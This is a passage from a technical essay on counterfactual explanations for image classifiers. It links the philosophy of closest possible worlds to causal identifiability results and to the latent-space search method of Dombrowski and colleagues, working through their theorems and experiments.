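Here S is the set of plausible images, f_j(x) is the classifier's confidence in class j, t is the target class, and Λ is the confidence threshold. The first condition makes t the classifier's top choice. If Λ is at least 0.5, the second condition already guarantees this, because the confidences add up to 1 and no other class can then have a higher one. With a lower threshold, such as 0.3, a confidence of 0.4 in the target class would meet the second condition even if another class had 0.6.

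The threshold determines how far the search has to go. Suppose that the classifier on the circle has the confidence

$$f_t(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-k(0.5-x_1)}},$$

where x₁ is the first number and k says how sharply the confidence rises. At a threshold of 0.5, the boundary lies at 60 degrees for any positive k. At 0.99, with k = 10, it lies at about 88 degrees. With k = 3, the confidence never exceeds 0.989 anywhere on the circle, so no plausible point meets the threshold. In such a case the search of Dombrowski and colleagues uses up its allotted steps and returns nothing.

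A higher threshold can also change the kind of edit. Suppose the hair can't get darker than black, at h = 1, and the stricter threshold requires h + 0.5b = 1.5. With the simple sum as the distance, the best solution is now h = 1 and b = 1. The edit now adds a beard only because the user asked for more confidence. The choice of threshold therefore depends on whether the user wants to see a change just large enough to flip the decision or an image that the classifier assigns to the new class with high confidence.

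The closest counterfactual also depends on the target class. If the classifier has three labels, and the upper and lower halves of the target region on the circle have different ones, then naming either label breaks the tie, while asking only for "some other label" leaves it in place. The changes that would turn a handwritten 5 into a 6 do little to explain why the classifier did not label it a 3. With two labels, as in the blond example, there is only one possible target.

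### When no closest image exists

Because the definition of S_{t,Λ} requires a confidence strictly above Λ, the set may technically have no closest member. On the circle, a strict condition would exclude the points at exactly 60 degrees. A point at 61 degrees would qualify, but one at 60.1 degrees would be closer, and one at 60.01 degrees closer still.

The same thing generally happens with real classifiers, whose confidence changes continuously as the image changes. Suppose x′ were the closest acceptable image, with a confidence above Λ. We could move a tiny distance from x′ back towards the original and the confidence would still be above Λ. The new image would be acceptable and closer than x′, so x′ could not have been the closest. The only exception is an original that already meets the condition, since it is its own closest counterfactual. The set S has a similar problem at its edges,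 because Dombrowski and colleagues let images deviate from the thin surface by strictly less than δ/2 in each direction that leads off it.

One can repair the definition by replacing "greater than Λ" with "at least Λ", including the edges of S, and requiring S to be compact. In a space with finitely many dimensions, a compact set is bounded and contains its own boundary. A continuous distance always reaches its minimum on a nonempty compact set, so a closest image exists, but it may not be unique. The points at 60 and −60 degrees, for example, belong to a compact set and are still equally close.

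The gap has little practical effect. Computers usually store brightness as whole numbers, so only finitely many images of a given size exist, and any non-empty finite set has a closest member. But the gap matters in proofs about "the" counterfactual. Philosophers had argued over the same problem long before anyone applied the idea to images.

### Stalnaker and Lewis on the closest world

Wachter and colleagues took the idea of the "closest possible world" from a debate in which philosophers disagreed about whether such a world exists and, if it does, whether there is only one.

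In *A Theory of Conditionals*, Stalnaker (1968) starts from how people judge a sentence of the form "If A, then B". They add A to their beliefs, adjust their other beliefs only as far as consistency requires, and check whether B is then true. To define when the sentence itself is true, he uses possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could be. A selection function takes A and the actual world and returns a single world in which A is true and which otherwise differs as little as possible from the actual one. The sentence is true if B is true in that world.

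The function has to meet some formal conditions. If A is already true, for instance, it must return the actual world, just as a picture that already has the target label needs no editing. Stalnaker's function always selects one world, but he says that the formal conditions are "far from sufficient to determine the function uniquely". The context has to supply the rest, just as it determines whom "everyone" covers in "everyone has left".

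In an essay first published in 1973 and included in *Philosophical Papers Volume II*, Lewis objects to the assumption that there is a single closest world. Bizet was French and Verdi was Italian. If they had been compatriots, would both have been French, or both Italian? Some fact might favour one answer, for instance if Verdi had narrowly escaped settling in France, but Lewis sees no reason to expect that there will always be such a fact. A world where both men had dual citizenship would not settle the question, because it would depart further from the actual world than necessary.

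His first revision requires B to be true in every closest world. "They would both have been French" and "They would both have been Italian" are then false, but "They would both have been French or both Italian" is true. For "might", B need only be true in some closest world, so they might have been French and they might have been Italian. Similarly, in the circle example, if the label had flipped, the second number would have been 0.87 in size, but it might have been positive and it might have been negative.

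*What If Bizet and Verdi had Been Compatriots?* describes two steps in this argument. The first is that the two worlds seem equally close, so there seems to be no reason to find one answer more acceptable than the other. The second is that there is no reason to regard one answer as true and the other as false. This step is more controversial, because there could be a fact that we have no way to discover.

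Lewis also rejects what he calls the Limit Assumption, that there is at least one closest world. Suppose he had been over 7 feet tall. For any world in which he is 7 feet plus some extra amount, there is another in which the extra amount is half as large, and that world seems closer to ours. He therefore prefers a rule that needs no closest world. "If A, then B" is true when some world with both A and B is closer than any world with A but without B. (If A is impossible, the sentence is automatically true.) The rule also works for the strict threshold on the circle. We can truly say that the point would have been less than 61 degrees from (1, 0), although no point is the closest.

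If Lewis had been over 7 feet tall, then by his rule he would have been under 7.1 feet, under 7.01 feet, and so on without end. No height above 7 feet satisfies all of these conclusions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Counterfactuals* explains that one can safely combine infinitely many such conclusions only if one accepts the Limit Assumption.

It also describes how Stalnaker answered both objections in the 1980s. On the Limit Assumption, he argued that very small differences usually don't count towards similarity. When we ask what would happen if a one-inch line were longer, differences below a millimetre or so may be irrelevant, in which case the sequence ends. For digital images, one level of brightness could be the smallest difference that counts.

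Stalnaker replied that when worlds tie for closest, the context may leave the selection function indeterminate. One acceptable function selects the world with two Frenchmen, and another selects the world with two Italians. A statement is determinately true only if it is true under every acceptable function, so "They would both have been French" is neither determinately true nor determinately false. He compared this to a colour patch on the border between red and not red.

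Lewis (1981), in *Ordering Semantics and Premise Semantics for Counterfactuals*, observes that Stalnaker treats what Lewis calls a tie between worlds as indeterminacy between orderings that break the tie in opposite ways. If there are finitely many worlds, a statement is true for Lewis exactly when it is true for Stalnaker no matter how the ties are broken. They still disagree about some of the other statements, which Lewis calls false and Stalnaker gives no truth value.

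Lewis discusses a third possibility, which he attributes to the philosopher John Pollock: two worlds may differ from ours in such different ways that neither is closer, yet they aren't tied. An image with darker hair and one with a new beard might be an example. Lewis replies that we can describe the same situation with many complete orderings and admit that nobody has decided between them. Each weighting of hair against beard gives one such ordering.

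This indeterminacy did not trouble Lewis much, because ordinary counterfactual statements are imprecise too, and people usually agree enough about which similarities matter to understand each other. But he granted that counterfactuals based on similarity have "no place in the language of the exact sciences". An image method needs a formula for distance, so it has to replace those shared expectations with exact numbers, and its answer can look more precise than the question was. Hajek (2025) makes a related criticism, that similarity orderings make various implausibly specific counterfactuals true. The first row of the hair and beard table gives an example: if the label had flipped, the hair would have been darker by exactly 0.8 and the beard would have grown by exactly 0.4.

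If we accept every weighting of hair against beard, we can conclude only that the hair would have been darker or there would have been more beard. We can say this in a sentence but can't show it in a single picture, because a picture has to show a particular shade of hair and a particular amount of beard.

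## Could enough data reveal the one true counterfactual?

The closest counterfactual depends on the distance and confidence threshold that the user chooses. The question "How would this picture have looked if the person had been older?" is about a person rather than a classifier, and it seems to have one correct answer. But even a very large set of portraits, with a record of each person's age, sex and hair colour, would not in general reveal that answer, because two accounts of how the portraits came about can fit all of them perfectly and still disagree about how this person would have looked.

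### Hidden inputs

In the framework of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the equations of a structural causal model have the form

$$x_i=f_i(\mathrm{pa}_i,\,u_i).$$

Here x_i is a feature, such as hair colour, and pa_i are its "parents", the features that directly affect it, such as age. The hidden input u_i stands for everything else that affects x_i, such as genes or luck. The model also includes a probability distribution for the hidden inputs. A causal diagram has an arrow from each parent to the feature it affects, and a dashed line between two features whose hidden inputs are related, but it leaves out the equations.

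Pearl's method for answering a counterfactual question has three steps. Suppose an index of greyness equals 0.01 times a person's age plus a hidden input, and a man of 30 has an index of 0.4. The first step, abduction, infers his hidden input from what we know about him, which gives 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1. The second step, action, sets his age to 70, regardless of what normally determines it. The third step, prediction, recomputes the index as 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.8. The hidden input stays at 0.1 because this is supposed to be the same man. If several hidden inputs are compatible with what we know, abduction gives each of them a probability, and the answer is a set of possible outcomes, each with a probability.

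A counterfactual differs from an ordinary prediction about an intervention because it keeps the hidden inputs fixed. *Pearl Causal Hierarchy on Image Data* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a photograph of a corgi on a lawn. A prediction of what corgi pictures look like when somebody adds an apple can show any corgi on any lawn, but a counterfactual for this photograph has to show the same corgi on the same patch of grass, with an apple added.

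Abduction needs the equations, and data may not be enough to determine them. *Counterfactual (Non-)identifiability of Learned SCMs* (Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman, 2023) gives a small example. A fair coin T lands on 0 or 1, and a hidden input U is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. When T is 1, the outcome is U in both models. When T is 0, the outcome is U − 1 in one model and −U in the other. Both models spread these outcomes evenly between −1 and 0, so they fit any amount of data equally well.

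Suppose the coin landed on 0 and the outcome was −0.9. What would the outcome have been if the coin had landed on 1? With U − 1, the hidden input must have been 0.1, so the answer is 0.1. With −U, the hidden input must have been 0.9, so the answer is 0.9. An experiment would not help, because the coin toss already makes this a perfect randomised experiment, and we still see each case with only one value of T.

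### Three explanations of grey hair

Pan and Bareinboim (2024), in *Counterfactual Image Editing*, show that the same problem affects images. In their setup, labelled features such as age and hair colour combine with hidden inputs to produce the image, and anyone can read the labelled features from the image without error. They prove that observational data almost never determine an image counterfactual, even if we know the exact probability of every combination of image and labels. They also prove that knowing the correct causal diagram as well still leaves the counterfactual undetermined.

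Their main example concerns a young man without grey hair. How likely is it that he would have had grey hair if he had been old? Let Y = 0 mean old and Y = 1 mean young. In every 1,000 portraits, the numbers are as follows:

| | Not grey | Grey | Share grey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old men | 216 | 144 | 40% |
| Young men | 128 | 32 | 20% |
| Old women | 144 | 96 | 40% |
| Young women | 192 | 48 | 20% |

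Pan and Bareinboim describe three models that produce this table. All three generate age and sex in the same way and have two independent hidden inputs, a and b, that affect the hair. Each is 0 or 1, and b is 1 for 20% of people.

In what we'll call the separate-causes model, old people have grey hair if a = 1 and young people have it if b = 1. The input a is 1 for 40% of people, which gives the shares in the table.

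In the added-cause model, b = 1 makes the hair grey at any age, and a = 1 makes it grey only in old people. Only 25% of people have a = 1. Again, 20% of young people have grey hair. An old person does not have grey hair only if both inputs are 0, which has probability 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6, so 40% of old people again have grey hair.

The common-cause model differs from the separate-causes model only in that hair colour depends on the hidden input that determines age, not on age itself. In the data, age and this hidden input always match, so both models give the same table.

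The young man has no grey hair, so his b must be 0 in every model. We set his age to old. In the separate-causes model, his hair depends on a, which we know nothing about, so the chance of grey hair is 0.4. In the added-cause model, it also depends on a, but the chance is 0.25. In the common-cause model, the chance is 0 because changing his age doesn't change the hidden input that caused it, so his hair stays the same.

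The causal diagram excludes the common-cause model because it has an arrow from age to hair and no dashed line between them. The common-cause model would need a dashed line and no arrow, since in that model age has no effect on hair and the two go together only because they share a hidden input. Under the diagram, making the whole population old would give 40% of them grey hair. In the common-cause model, the 40% who had been young would keep their old rate of 20%, and the total would be 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 32%. An experiment that assigned ages at random, if one were possible, could therefore distinguish the common-cause model from the other two. It could not distinguish those two from each other, because both predict grey hair in 40% of people made old and 20% of people made young.

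### How far the data and the diagram narrow the answer

Pan and Bareinboim take the range of possible answers from a general formula, which gives 0.25 to 0.5. Simple counting leads to the same numbers. Imagine 100 men, and suppose that n of them would be grey at either age. According to the data, 20 would be grey if young, so 20 − n would be grey only if young. Similarly, 40 would be grey if old, so 40 − n would be grey only if old. This step relies on the diagram, because without a hidden link between age and hair, young men and old men are the same mixture of types. Our man is one of the 80 who would not be grey if young, so his chance of being grey if old is

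$$\frac{40-n}{80}.$$

Since n can be anything from 0 to 20, the chance can be anything from 0.5 down to 0.25. Both remaining models fall within these limits:

| Men out of 100 who would be grey | Added cause | Separate causes | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| At either age | 20 | 8 | 0 |
| Only if old | 20 | 32 | 40 |
| Only if young | 0 | 12 | 20 |
| At neither age | 60 | 48 | 40 |
| Chance for the young man | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

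The separate-causes model includes 12 men who would have grey hair if young but not if old, which seems biologically odd. If we assume that no such men exist, n must be 20 and the chance is exactly 0.25. This unique answer would come from our beliefs about hair, not from the portraits, and it could be wrong. Pan and Bareinboim treat the separate-causes model as true in their example, so the correct answer there is 0.4.

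The limits can also be too wide to be useful. Pan and Bareinboim consider smiling, which has no label in this example. Suppose half the people of every age smile. In one model, a coin toss decides who smiles, and age has no effect. In another, the coin toss still decides, but its result is reversed for young people, so ageing a young person always flips the smile. Both models fit the portraits and the diagram. If a young man isn't smiling, his chance of smiling in the older picture is 0 in the first model and 1 in the second. We would reject the second model without hesitation, but only because we know something about faces that is in neither the portraits nor the diagram.

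### Choosing which features must be right

Pan and Bareinboim respond with a weaker requirement. The user names a "care set" of features that must change or stay the same for the right causal reasons. An estimate is acceptable if the model behind it fits the data and its probabilities for those features lie within the limits. If the care set contains only age and sex, the older picture must show a man, because age does not affect sex in the diagram, but the hair is unrestricted. If the user adds hair colour, the chance of grey hair must be between 0.25 and 0.5. An editor that only adds wrinkles would then fail, because it would never produce grey hair.

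Pan and Bareinboim prove that any model that follows the diagram and fits the data exactly will meet this standard. They build one by using a separate neural network for each feature, which receives only that feature's parents and the appropriate hidden inputs. They tested the method on coloured handwritten digits, some with a blue bar across the top, using equations they had written. Higher digits were less likely to have a bar, and colour and digit were correlated although neither affected the other. If a red 3 with a bar is changed into a 6, it should stay red, and the bar should vanish with a probability of at least 0.66. A standard generator conditioned on the labels often changed the colour and rarely removed the bar. Another method kept both the colour and the bar. The estimates from Pan and Bareinboim's method stayed within the limits.

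Those limits can still be wide. When a red 4 without a bar becomes green, a bar should appear with a probability between 0.12 and 1, so a method that adds a bar in an eighth of cases and a method that always adds one would both be within the limits.

Pan and Bareinboim also tried the method on celebrity portraits in which 71% of the young people were women and 66% of the old people were men. In their examples, the competing methods sometimes changed a person's sex when making them older, but theirs did not. Nobody knows the true counterfactuals for these portraits, and the guarantee applies only if the diagram is correct and the network fits the data perfectly. The guarantee also covers only labelled features. They leave unlabelled ones, such as the smile in their own example, to future work.

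### Assumptions that restore a single answer

A counterfactual is identifiable if all models that satisfy the assumptions and fit the data give the same answer for it. In *Counterfactual Identifiability of Bijective Causal Models*, Nasr-Esfahany, Alizadeh and Shah (2023) look for assumptions strong enough to guarantee this. They start with bijective mechanisms, in which each outcome comes from exactly one hidden input once the parents are fixed, so abduction finds a single hidden input for each observation.

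This isn't enough by itself, because both mechanisms in the coin example are bijective but give different counterfactuals. The counterfactual is unique if the outcome is a single number, there is no hidden confounding, and the outcome rises with the hidden input for every value of the parents (or falls for every value), because such a mechanism preserves ranks. An outcome of −0.9 is at the 10th percentile of outcomes when the coin lands on 0, so its counterpart must be at the 10th percentile when the coin lands on 1, which is 0.1. These conditions exclude the rule −U because it falls with U, while the outcome for T = 1 rises with U.

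The same idea picks out a single answer for grey hair. Suppose each man has one hidden tendency to go grey, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and hair is grey above 0.8 in the young and above 0.6 in the old. The young man's tendency is below 0.8, and he would be grey if old only if it lies between 0.6 and 0.8, which has a probability of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. (This mechanism isn't bijective, since many tendencies give the same colour, but it does keep the men in order.)

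The assumption is sometimes easy to defend. Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues apply their method to video streaming, where the hidden input is the capacity of the slowest link in the network. At any given video quality, more capacity means faster downloads. But an image has thousands of hidden inputs, and it is unclear what it would mean for a portrait to rise with all of them. Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues say they do not know how to extend the assumption to many dimensions. Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman prove that when the hidden input has many dimensions, the counterfactual is not identifiable without some further restriction, even with a known diagram and no hidden confounding.

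Two dimensions are enough to see why. Suppose two independent standard Gaussian hidden inputs determine how wide a person's jaw is and how high their forehead is, relative to other people of the same age. In one model, a person's two numbers stay the same at every age. In a second model, the pair (a, b) is unchanged for young people but becomes (−b, a) for old people, which is a quarter turn. The turn does not change the distribution of the pairs, so both models produce the same population of young faces and the same population of old ones. But they can disagree about an individual. A young man at (2, 0) has a wide jaw and an average forehead. In the first model he would still be at (2, 0) when old, while in the second he would be at (0, 2), with an average jaw and a high forehead.

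Turning the hidden inputs in the same way at every age would not change the counterfactuals, because abduction and prediction would cancel it out. Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues prove that two bijective mechanisms give the same counterfactuals exactly when the same relabelling of the hidden inputs converts one mechanism into the other for all values of the parents. The turn above applies only to the old, so it changes the counterfactuals.

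They do have a result for many dimensions, but it needs an extra observed variable that accounts for all the dependence between the parents and the hidden inputs and strongly influences the hidden inputs. If the outcome consists of d numbers, this variable must take at least d + 1 different values, which is 196,609 for a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels. A continuous variable could take that many values, but it is hard to think of one for portraits that would meet the other conditions.

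### Optimal transport

De Sousa Ribeiro, Santhirasekaram and Glocker (2025), in *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport*, propose a way to do without this variable. For each setting of the parents, many functions T turn the distribution of hidden inputs into the right distribution of images. They choose the one that moves the points as little as possible on average:

$$\min_T\;\mathbb E\,\|u-T(u)\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad T(u)\sim P(x\mid\mathrm{pa}).$$

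Yann Brenier proved that, under suitable conditions, there is exactly one such function. In the jaw and forehead example, the hidden inputs and the faces have the same distribution at each age, so the function that moves the points least leaves every point where it is. This rules out the quarter turn, which moves nearly every point.

De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues emphasise that the chosen function is monotone. In several dimensions, this means that the difference between two outcomes is never more than 90 degrees from the difference between their hidden inputs. The function is unique because it has minimal cost, since monotonicity alone would also allow a 45-degree rotation.

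They also claim that the counterfactuals are monotone, so that an intervention doesn't reverse the ranks of individuals, a property they consider important for fairness. This can't be true in general. Suppose that hidden inputs (a, b) give a young face the measurements (a, 10b) and an old face the measurements (5a + 2b, 2a + b). Each rule is the optimal way to transport the hidden inputs to its population. Two young people whose measurements differ by (1, −10) have hidden inputs that differ by (1, −1), so their older versions differ by (3, 1). The dot product of the two differences is 1 × 3 − 10 × 1 = −7. Because it is negative, the differences are more than 90 degrees apart, and the counterfactuals aren't monotone. They are still unique, but uniqueness doesn't guarantee that ranks are preserved.

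The answer is unique only once certain choices have been made. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that the distribution chosen for the hidden inputs can affect the counterfactuals, and their main theorem fixes it as uniform. The squared distance in the formula is another choice, and storing the same images on a different brightness scale could change which function minimises it. There is also no reason why ageing should follow the minimising function. If it does not, the method still returns a single answer, but that answer may be wrong, just as the assumption about tendencies to go grey gives 0.25 when the truth is 0.4.

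### Do real images meet these conditions?

The transport theorem assumes that there is no hidden confounding and that the images have positive density throughout a bounded, convex region. Portraits fit the second assumption poorly, because they lie on a thin surface in pixel space and so have no ordinary density there. The surface isn't convex either, since the average of two portraits looks like a double exposure. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues suggest adding a little noise to the images, which gives them a density. But uniform noise only thickens the surface and leaves it curved, so the region still isn't convex. Gaussian noise gives every point in pixel space positive density, which makes the region convex but unbounded.

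Their first experiment used points on ellipses, where the true counterfactuals are known. The hidden inputs were the two numbers that determine an ellipse's shape, and the task was to draw the whole ellipse from a single point on it. With no hidden confounding, the average error was 0.76%, compared with 607% for an earlier invertible model by Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues.

De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues then tested their method on 192 by 192 pixel chest X-rays, using a diagram that links sex, race, age and disease to the image. One test compared how well a classifier recognised the intended attribute in edited images and in real ones. After changes of race, the gap was 0.05 percentage points, compared with 8.64 for an earlier method. The version with optimal transport did better on race than a flow without it but worse on disease, which they think may reflect hidden confounding or a poor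 approximation to the optimal function. They warn that good scores on such tests do not show that the counterfactuals are causally correct. They also tested reversibility, which is whether undoing the change brings back the original. The model that flips every smile would pass that test too, because making the man young again would flip his smile back.

Recent image systems assume much of this. *Causal-Adapter* (2026) adds a small trainable network to an existing text-to-image diffusion model. Its attribute equations have the same form as the greyness index, a function of the parents plus a hidden number, so each attribute has one counterfactual value once the function is known. The user also has to supply the causal diagram. For the rest of the picture, the system works backwards from the photograph to the noise that would generate it, then generates a new picture from the same noise with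 the changed attributes. This gives a single picture, but the quarter turn shows that hidden inputs can be recoverable and still play different roles at different ages.

### What counts as the same picture

Reusing the hidden inputs also requires deciding what they include. Zečević and colleagues show a photograph of a cake and three attempts to turn it into a pistachio cake, each based on different beliefs about the hidden inputs. One keeps the wooden serving plate and nearly the same viewpoint, but looks the least like pistachio. Another has pieces of pistachio on top, but the dishes are new and the camera angle is very different. The third is a compromise, with a cake noticeably wider than the original. Zečević and colleagues consider none of the three ideal, but they think any of them would be good enough for most purposes.

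The requested change can also be vague, and more photographs would not settle what the user meant. Zečević and colleagues give the example of a sitting bird that is supposed to spread its wings. The request doesn't specify how far or at what angle, and the bird also has to change its posture. "Older" is similarly vague, since a man of 25 would be older at either 50 or 80.

### Changing the past instead of the laws

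So far, the action step has always overridden whatever normally determines a person's age. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022) connects this to Lewis, who imagined a "small miracle" that breaks the laws of nature locally and leaves the past as it was. An intervention in a causal model works the same way. It replaces one equation and can affect only what lies downstream of it, as *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) points out. A backtracking counterfactual keeps all the equations and changes the hidden inputs instead. If the man had been older, he would have been born earlier, so he might also have had different clothes and a different haircut.

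The two readings can give different pictures. In Pan and Bareinboim's models, a person is female if exactly one of two hidden inputs is 1. One of these inputs also determines age, and is 1 for young people, so a young man has a 1 for both. If we intervene on his age, he becomes an old man. If we backtrack and change only the input behind his age, only the other input is still 1, so he becomes an old woman. A backtracking analysis could also change the other input, which would keep him male, but then somebody has to decide which changes to the past count as small.

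Backtracking doesn't give a unique chance of grey hair either. The common-cause model now gives 0.4, the same as the separate-causes model, because changing the hidden input behind age also changes the hair. But the added-cause model still gives 0.25.

*Backtracking Counterfactuals* presents the approach as a complement to the usual one, with diagnosis as an important use. Explaining a classifier is a kind of diagnosis. The classifier computes its label from the picture, so if we intervene on the label and set it to "blond", the picture doesn't change. To find out what the picture would have been like if the classifier had called it blond, we have to keep the classifier fixed and change its input, as a search for a counterfactual explanation does.

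## How does a search in latent space stay near the manifold?

A search for a counterfactual explanation need not change the pixels directly. It can change the code from which a generator produces the picture. Dombrowski and colleagues do this in five steps:

1. Find a code z for the original image x, so that the generator's output g(z) equals x or comes close to it.
2. Work out how the classifier's confidence in the target class, f_t(g(z)), would change with each number in the code.
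3. Move the code a small step in the direction that raises this confidence.
4. Decode the new code and run the classifier on the resulting image.
5. Return the image if the confidence exceeds the chosen threshold Λ. Otherwise go back to step 2, or give up after a set number of steps.

Written as a formula, the third step is

$$z^{(i+1)} = z^{(i)} + \eta\,\frac{\partial (f_t\circ g)}{\partial z}\bigl(z^{(i)}\bigr),$$

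where η is the step size. Neither network needs further training, so one generator can serve for many classifiers. The same search also works on a network that outputs a quantity instead of a label.

### What the generator does to the gradient

Let J be the matrix of the generator's derivatives, which records how much each pixel changes with each number in the code. By the chain rule, the slope of the confidence with respect to the code is Jᵀ times its slope with respect to the pixels. When the code moves by η times this slope, the image moves by about J times as much:

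$$g\bigl(z^{(i+1)}\bigr)\approx g\bigl(z^{(i)}\bigr)+\eta\,JJ^{\top}\frac{\partial f_t}{\partial x}.$$

A pixel search would change the image by η ∂f_t/∂x. To first order, a latent search differs only in multiplying this step by JJᵀ, the inverse of the metric (the rule for measuring distances) that the generator carries over from latent space to the images. If a unit step in the code moves the image by σ in some direction, JJᵀ multiplies the gradient in that direction by σ². One factor of σ comes from converting the pixel gradient into a step in the code, and the other from converting that step back into a change of pixels. Changes in directions that the generator barely uses, where σ is small, therefore almost disappear.

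Suppose an image consists of two numbers, u and v. Real images vary widely in u but have only slight noise in v, with a standard deviation of 0.01. A generator that fits them turns a code of two standard Gaussian numbers, (z₁, z₂), into the image (z₁, 0.01z₂). JJᵀ then multiplies the first component of the gradient by 1 and the second by 0.0001. Let the classifier's score be u + 10v, and let the label flip when the score reaches 2. From the original image (0, 0), a pixel search moves in the direction (1, 10) and a latent search moves in the direction (1, 0.001).

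| Search | Final u | Final v | v in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels, plain gradient | 0.02 | 0.198 | 19.8 |
| Code, plain gradient | 1.98 | 0.002 | 0.2 |
| Code, Adam | 1.82 | 0.018 | 1.8 |

The last row uses Adam, as Dombrowski and colleagues do in their experiments, instead of the plain gradient. Adam is a standard optimiser that divides the step for each number by the recent size of its gradient. Here it moves both numbers of the code by equal amounts, so the generator shrinks the movement in v only once. The image still ends up far closer to the real images than after a pixel search, but the formula with JJᵀ overstates how well the search stays near the manifold.

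The result also depends on the classifier. If the score is u + 1000v, the plain latent search ends at u = 0.02 and v = 0.002. The image is still only 0.2 standard deviations from the surface, but now 99% of the change in the score comes from v, the noise. The search flipped the label without any change that a person would call meaningful.

### Two theorems and their conditions

Dombrowski and colleagues prove a theorem for normalizing flows, the invertible generators whose codes have as many dimensions as the image. If the Kullback–Leibler divergence between real and generated images is below some ε smaller than 1, and real images lie within a thickness δ of a surface, then the factor for every direction leading off the surface tends to zero as δ does.

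The proof starts from the fact that at least 1 − ε of the flow's probability has to fall inside the thin layer of real images. The Gaussian density in latent space has a fixed maximum, so a region that holds most of the probability can't be tiny. The flow has to press this region into a layer of thickness δ, so a unit step in the code should move the image off the surface by only about δ. The factor is then about δ², which matches the 0.0001 in the example.

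However, the proof limits only the total probability, not the slope at a given point. For example, the flow that turns (z₁, z₂) into (z₁, δz₂ + 0.1δ sin(z₁/δ)) adds a small ripple to a flow that fits the data perfectly. The divergence between the two is only about 0.0025 however small δ becomes, but the ripple has a slope of up to 0.1, so the factor for the second direction keeps returning to 0.01 and does not tend to zero. The theorem seems to need a further condition that excludes such ripples. In this case, any ordinary code still produces an image within a few δ of the surface.

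The second theorem covers generators with shorter codes, namely autoencoders and generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN trains its generator to make images that a second network classifies as real rather than generated. Both kinds of generator can't move the image at all in most pixel directions, so the factor in those directions is exactly zero. For the remaining directions off the surface, the theorem assumes that the generator can produce every image on the surface and some images on either side of it. If a line crosses the layer of real images and the corresponding path in latent space has length L, the factor is below δ²/L², which tends to zero with δ.

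This works only if L stays the same as the layer gets thinner. A generator that outputs its code (z₁, z₂) unchanged covers the surface and extends beyond it, but the path across the layer then has length δ, and the factor is 1 for any δ. In the proof, L stays constant because the layer is shrunk by a change of coordinates that also changes the generator. In effect, this assumes that the generator has learned how thin the data are, an assumption the theorem doesn't state.

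Neither theorem determines how small the factor will be for a particular trained generator, whose δ and error are fixed. The theorems also don't limit the classifier's gradient, which can outweigh a small factor, as it did for the score u + 1000v. Dombrowski and colleagues therefore also measured JJᵀ in their trained flows, averaging over 100 images from each data set. They found a few large factors and many small ones, as one would expect if the flows had learned a thin surface. For photographs, though, nobody can check independently that the large factors belong to directions along the true surface.

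### The first crossing is rarely the closest point

The algorithm of Dombrowski and colleagues returns the first acceptable image on its path, which can be far from the closest one, as their definition requires. This can happen even in a latent space with two numbers, a and b. Suppose the score is a + b², the label flips at 4, and the search starts at (0, 0). The slope in b is zero there, so the search moves along a and stops at (4, 0), a distance of 4 from the start. The closest points with the target label, (0.5, 1.87) and (0.5, −1.87), are only 1.94 away. A large step size can increase the distance further, because the search checks the confidence only after each step and may overshoot the boundary.

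The researchers argue that their counterfactuals still resemble the originals, and support this with measured distances. The average distances help check similarity, but they can't show that any particular counterfactual is the closest one to its original.

### What the experiments found

The helix experiment was close to an ideal case for the theorems. Dombrowski and colleagues sampled each point's third coordinate uniformly between −4 and 4 and used its sine and cosine as the other two. They trained the flow on 500 fresh points in each of 5,000 rounds, and the classifier only had to tell positive from negative third coordinates. The typical pixel search ended 2.34 units from the curve, which is more than the helix's width of 2 units.

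The image experiments used flows and classifiers trained on three collections. The searches turned handwritten fours from MNIST into nines, made CelebA portraits blond, and changed healthy chest X-rays from CheXpert so that the classifier would detect cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart. The classifiers were right on 99%, 94% and 86% of test images, respectively. In the examples shown, the gap at the top of the four closes into a loop while the stroke keeps its width and slant. The portraits change mainly in the hair, and the X-rays become brighter in the middle, so that the heart looks larger.

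They then measured how far each search had moved, both in pixels and in the flow's codes:

| Average distance from the original | MNIST | CelebA | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|
| In pixels, after a pixel search | 2.54 | 2.84 | 1.59 |
| In pixels, after a latent search | 4.82 | 19.10 | 13.69 |
| In codes, after a pixel search | 41.86 | 473.72 | 355.50 |
| In codes, after a latent search | 35.26 | 138.35 | 64.90 |

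On portraits and X-rays, the pixel search changes the code far more than the latent search does. On MNIST the difference is small. The counterfactual nines are hardly minimal edits by the flow's measure of distance, since they lie almost as far from their own originals (35.26) as from fours in general (39.91).

The same figures can be used to check roughly whether the flows were well trained. Two unrelated codes of n standard Gaussian numbers lie about √(2n) apart. For an MNIST digit, which has 784 pixels, this distance is 39.6, very near the measured 39.91. For a colour portrait of 64 by 64 pixels, it is about 157, but the average distance between a counterfactual and the portraits in the original class was 380. Either the codes of real portraits do not follow the Gaussian that the theorem assumes, or the researchers recorded them on a different scale.

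Dombrowski and colleagues also tested whether the edited images resembled the target class by measures other than the classifier that had guided the search. For each collection, they trained a support vector machine, a simpler type of classifier, with accuracies of 92%, 85% and 70%. The latent counterfactuals changed the support vector machine's label significantly more often than the adversarial examples did. The ten training images nearest to each counterfactual also belonged to the target class more often than those nearest to each adversarial example.

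A third check, called IM1, uses two autoencoders, one trained only on the target class and the other only on the original class:

$$\mathrm{IM1}=\frac{\|x'-\mathrm{AE}_t(x')\|}{\|x'-\mathrm{AE}_{c_0}(x')\|+\varepsilon}.$$

IM1 divides the error that the target-class autoencoder AE_t makes when it reconstructs the edited image x′ by the error of the original-class autoencoder AE_{c₀}, plus a small ε to avoid division by zero. A value below 1 means the image fits the target class better than the original class. On CelebA, the average was 1.160 for the originals, 1.144 after a pixel search and 0.807 after a latent search. On MNIST, the averages were 2.250, 1.603 and 1.056, so even after the latent search, the average counterfactual nine still fitted the fours slightly better than the nines. Other researchers have criticised IM1, as Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge.

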